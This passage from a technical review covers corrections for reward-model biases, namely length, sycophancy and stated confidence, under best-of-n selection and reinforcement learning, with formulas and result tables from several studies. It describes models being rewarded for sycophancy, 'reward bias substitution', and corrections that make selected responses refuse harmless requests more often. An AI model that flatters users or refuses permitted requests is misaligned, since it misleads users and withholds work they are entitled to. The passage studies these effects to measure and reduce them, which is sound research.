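With α = 1 the removal is complete. If the final layer is linear with weights w, the score becomes r − α(p·h)(w·p), so this is also a kind of penalty. Here p·h measures the trait as the reward model represents it, and w·p is its weight in the score. Nobody has to choose λ, and a trait with no weight in the score gets no penalty.

### Side effects on other traits

A penalty on trait g changes the covariance between the score and any other trait k:

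Cov(r − λg, k) = Cov(r, k) − λ·Cov(g, k)

Penalizing a trait g strengthens selection for another trait k if k is more common in responses with little g. Suppose that, within each prompt, reward correlates at 0.4 with length and 0.1 with directness, and that length and directness correlate at −0.3 because hedging adds words. A penalty that exactly removes the correlation between score and length raises the correlation between score and directness from 0.10 to 0.24. If the variables are jointly normal, the best-of-64 winner then goes from 0.23 to 0.56 standard deviations more direct than average.

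The same penalty can also have the opposite side effect. If the number of list items correlates at 0.1 with reward and 0.5 with length, the penalty lowers its correlation with the score to −0.11, and selection starts to favor responses with fewer list items.

### Subtracting a sycophancy score

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a penalty directly under best-of-n. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations, on about 400 examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. The corrected score is

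r′ = r − λS

where S is the probe's sycophancy score. They set λ so that, among 32 responses to one prompt, the penalty varied on average 0.75 times as much as the reward.

The base policy, OpenChat-3.5, commented on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. To measure feedback sycophancy, the researchers had GPT-4 judge which comments were more positive, as Sharma and colleagues had done. They used two reward models to select from up to 32 responses: the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM, trained on human and AI preferences, and the 7-billion-parameter Starling-RM, trained only on AI preferences.

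| Reward model | Poems | Sycophancy as n grows, no penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 300 | Rises | Falls |
| Starling-RM | 100 | Falls | Falls faster |

The penalty was strong enough to reverse the trend under UltraRM. If reward and sycophancy score were unrelated within each prompt, a penalty of this size would put the best-of-32 winner's sycophancy score about 1.2 standard deviations below average, while keeping 80 percent of the usual gain in reward.

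However, Papadatos and Freedman did not measure the quality of the selected comments. In the probe's training data on poems, the sycophantic examples were clearly positive or negative and the others were neutral. The penalty may therefore favor bland comments, which would reduce measured sycophancy without making the feedback more accurate.

A penalty on agreement also must not apply when the user is right. Papadatos and Freedman found that a probe trained only on questions of opinion would penalize all agreement, so they added factual questions on which agreeing with a correct user counted as non-sycophantic. But when Fein and colleagues tried to remove an agreement direction from their five reward models, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions on factual questions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm.

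### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

Shapira and colleagues derived how large a penalty on agreement needs to be. Their correction applies when the user holds a false belief, and subtracts λ from the score of each response that agrees with it:

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

β is the strength of reinforcement learning, as before. The average of e^(βr) is m₁ over the base policy's agreeing responses and m₀ over its correcting ones. Subtracting λ from every agreeing response divides m₁ by e^(βλ), which makes the two averages equal. By their covariance identity, training then leaves the rate of agreement where it was. If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, training reduces agreement by itself and the penalty is zero.

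The correction is the smallest in that, of all policies that agree with the user no more often than the base policy, it gives the one with the lowest KL divergence from the uncorrected RL solution. It does not reduce the base policy's existing sycophancy, so a model that sides with the user 92 percent of the time would continue to do so.

The formula is for reinforcement learning, but it also applies to best-of-n when both groups' scores are Gaussian with equal spread. In that case λ is the reward tilt, and subtracting it makes the two distributions identical, so selection leaves agreement unchanged at every n. When the spreads differ, λ depends on β. If agreeing responses score 0.5 higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, λ is 0.72 at β = 1 and 1.16 at β = 3. Under best-of-n, the required penalty would similarly depend on n, and one chosen for a small pool could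 be too weak for a large one.

Shapira and colleagues write that this part of their work "remains theoretical". It requires a detector for both false beliefs and agreement with them, and they warn that optimization could exploit the detector's mistakes. A single λ for all prompts would be more practical than one for each prompt, but it would hold only average agreement steady, so agreement could still rise on some prompts.

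### Two length corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues compared two length corrections on the five reward models from the earlier length tests: the published trend removal, which nearly eliminated the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval, and the direction removal of Fein and colleagues. Each reward model selected from the same pools of 64 responses as in the earlier tests. The next table gives the within-prompt correlations between length and score.

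| Reward model | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Trend removed | Direction removed | GSM8K, uncorrected | Trend removed | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
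| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.07 | −0.01 |

After the trend was removed, the four newer models favored shorter responses on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K. The fitted trend partly reflects differences between prompts. On GSM8K, harder problems probably have longer solutions and lower scores. Removing that downward trend would give longer solutions to the same problem an undeserved bonus.

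The next table shows the effect on the selected responses. The length-adjusted win rates compare each corrected model's choices with the uncorrected model's, so 50 percent means no change.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate, trend removed | Direction removed | GSM8K accuracy, uncorrected | Trend removed | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
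| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Trend removal made AllenAI-Llama-8B 3.6 points less accurate on GSM8K, a drop that is probably not due to chance, given the 807 problems. Its other effects were small, with statistically significant gains for two models on AlpacaEval and losses for two.

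Direction removal did better, improving the AlpacaEval win rate for four of the five reward models and bringing every within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval closer to zero. On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, the oldest model. The two papers share three authors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

AllenAI-Llama-8B lost the most on AlpacaEval even though direction removal almost eliminated its correlation with length. The model had slightly favored shorter responses before the correction, and that preference may have been useful. The removed direction may also have carried information about something other than length. A near-zero correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that a correction worked.

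### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to each prompt. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus λ for every 100 tokens. They trained four models with different random seeds at each of three values of λ. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, while MMLU is multiple-choice.

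| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned after an objection | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The stronger penalty shortened responses as intended, but the models became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Their stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

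A length penalty blocks one way of raising the score, so training relies more on another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They expected the penalty to affect confidence because it discourages hedging, which reward models also penalize.

The penalty clearly did harm, but the evidence that it shifted the bias to confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. The penalty may simply have made the model worse at answering factual questions. The researchers did not test whether the score depended more on confidence after the penalty. The 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is also wide, from 0.29 to 0.52, and the experiment used only one reward model and one starting model.

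A length penalty under best-of-n could also favor direct answers, but it could not damage the base policy's knowledge. It would affect TriviaQA answers only if the program also used the penalized score to select them.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every response in it is known.

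Their proof uses a reward model whose score is the sum of length, confidence and true quality. The correction removes length from the sum. In the test set, the three traits are unrelated. In the base policy's responses, length is correlated with the other two, and the correlations differ from one base policy to another. With reinforcement learning of strength β, removing length changes the averages of the other traits by

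change in confidence = −β · correlation of length with confidence

change in quality = −β · correlation of length with quality

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome, in the paper's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | None | +0.5β | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5β | +0.5β | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | −0.5β | Slightly negative | Bias substitution |
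| 0 | 0.5 | None | −0.5β | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the base policy. They use the same reward model, correction and test set, so every test score is the same.

The labels are a little misleading because the paper counts any change in another unwanted trait as redirection, even a decrease. In the second row, confidence falls and quality rises, which seems better than the outcome in the first. But the proof also holds if the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5, and then confidence rises.

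Best-of-n has the same problem. With the correlations in the first row, the correction doubles the gain in quality at n = 64, from 0.83 to 1.66 standard deviations, but with those in the last row, it reduces the gain from 1.76 to 1.66.

The theorem assumes that the test responses don't come from the base policy. A developer who tests on responses from the base policy can estimate the effects of selection directly.

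### Corrections that report gains

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works. Twelve reported better responses after selection or training with the corrected reward, and five reported lower quality in at least one setting. The other 13 did not measure how the correction itself affected response quality.

The survey describes several gains from 2026. FiMi-RM, which fits a curved relationship between length and reward, improved length-controlled win rates and shortened responses in all seven settings tested, including best-of-n. CDA, which trains the reward model on additional altered response pairs, raised the length-controlled win rate after PPO from 19 to 37 percent. CROME also adds altered training pairs, and raised the length-controlled win rate after DPO from 52 to 60 percent. Under best-of-n, however, the responses CROME selected refused harmless requests more often than those selected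 by the uncorrected reward model, by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points at every n tested.

These results are good evidence that a correction can improve quality as the benchmark measures it. They provide little evidence about confidence or sycophancy, which none of these three works measured in the selected or trained responses.

Shinoda and colleagues corrected five biases at once: length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and overlap with the prompt's wording. They found the neurons most strongly correlated with each feature and fixed each neuron's activity at its median, changing less than 2 percent of all neurons. To test the correction, they took five responses to each of 60,000 prompts and used DPO to train a model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. The table shows AlpacaEval results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with the 2-billion-parameter reward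 model GRM.

| Correction to GRM | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,193 | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Length penalty | 1,571 | 40.2% | 44.5% |
| Trend removed | 2,119 | 47.6% | 39.8% |
| Neurons fixed at their medians | 2,201 | 50.1% | 41.9% |

The length penalty had the best length-controlled win rate and the worst ordinary one, so whether it succeeded depends on how much of the judge's preference for long answers is justified. With Llama, fixing the neurons improved both rates without shortening the responses, but with Gemma-2-9b-it it slightly lowered the ordinary win rate. The researchers did not report how often the trained models' responses contained bold text, exclamation marks or the other corrected features.

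In their tests on RM-Bench, removing the length trend from the reward model FsfairX overcorrected its bias. Accuracy fell from 88 to 60 percent on the easy part, where style favors the better answer, and rose from 50 to 80 percent on the hard part. Overall accuracy stayed at 71 percent, so it did not show that the bias had reversed.

### Measuring several traits after selection

Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to use the corrected reward model in best-of-n or a short training run, then measure quality and several traits the correction did not target. They also recommend testing at least two base policies from different model families, since the same correction can help one and harm another.

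Comparing best-of-n results before and after a correction takes little extra work. A developer can score one stored sample pool with both the original and the corrected reward model, then use the subset method from *WebGPT* to calculate quality and each trait at every smaller n. Because both models score the same responses, small differences between their results are easier to detect.

A correction can work better at partial strength, so weaker versions are also worth testing. Fein and colleagues removed directions linked to stated confidence, then measured again how well preferred confidence ratings correlated with correctness. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at half strength but fell to 0.10 at full strength. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full strength worked best, raising the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. If no strength improves the selected responses, the trait probably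 carries useful information that the correction removes along with the bias.
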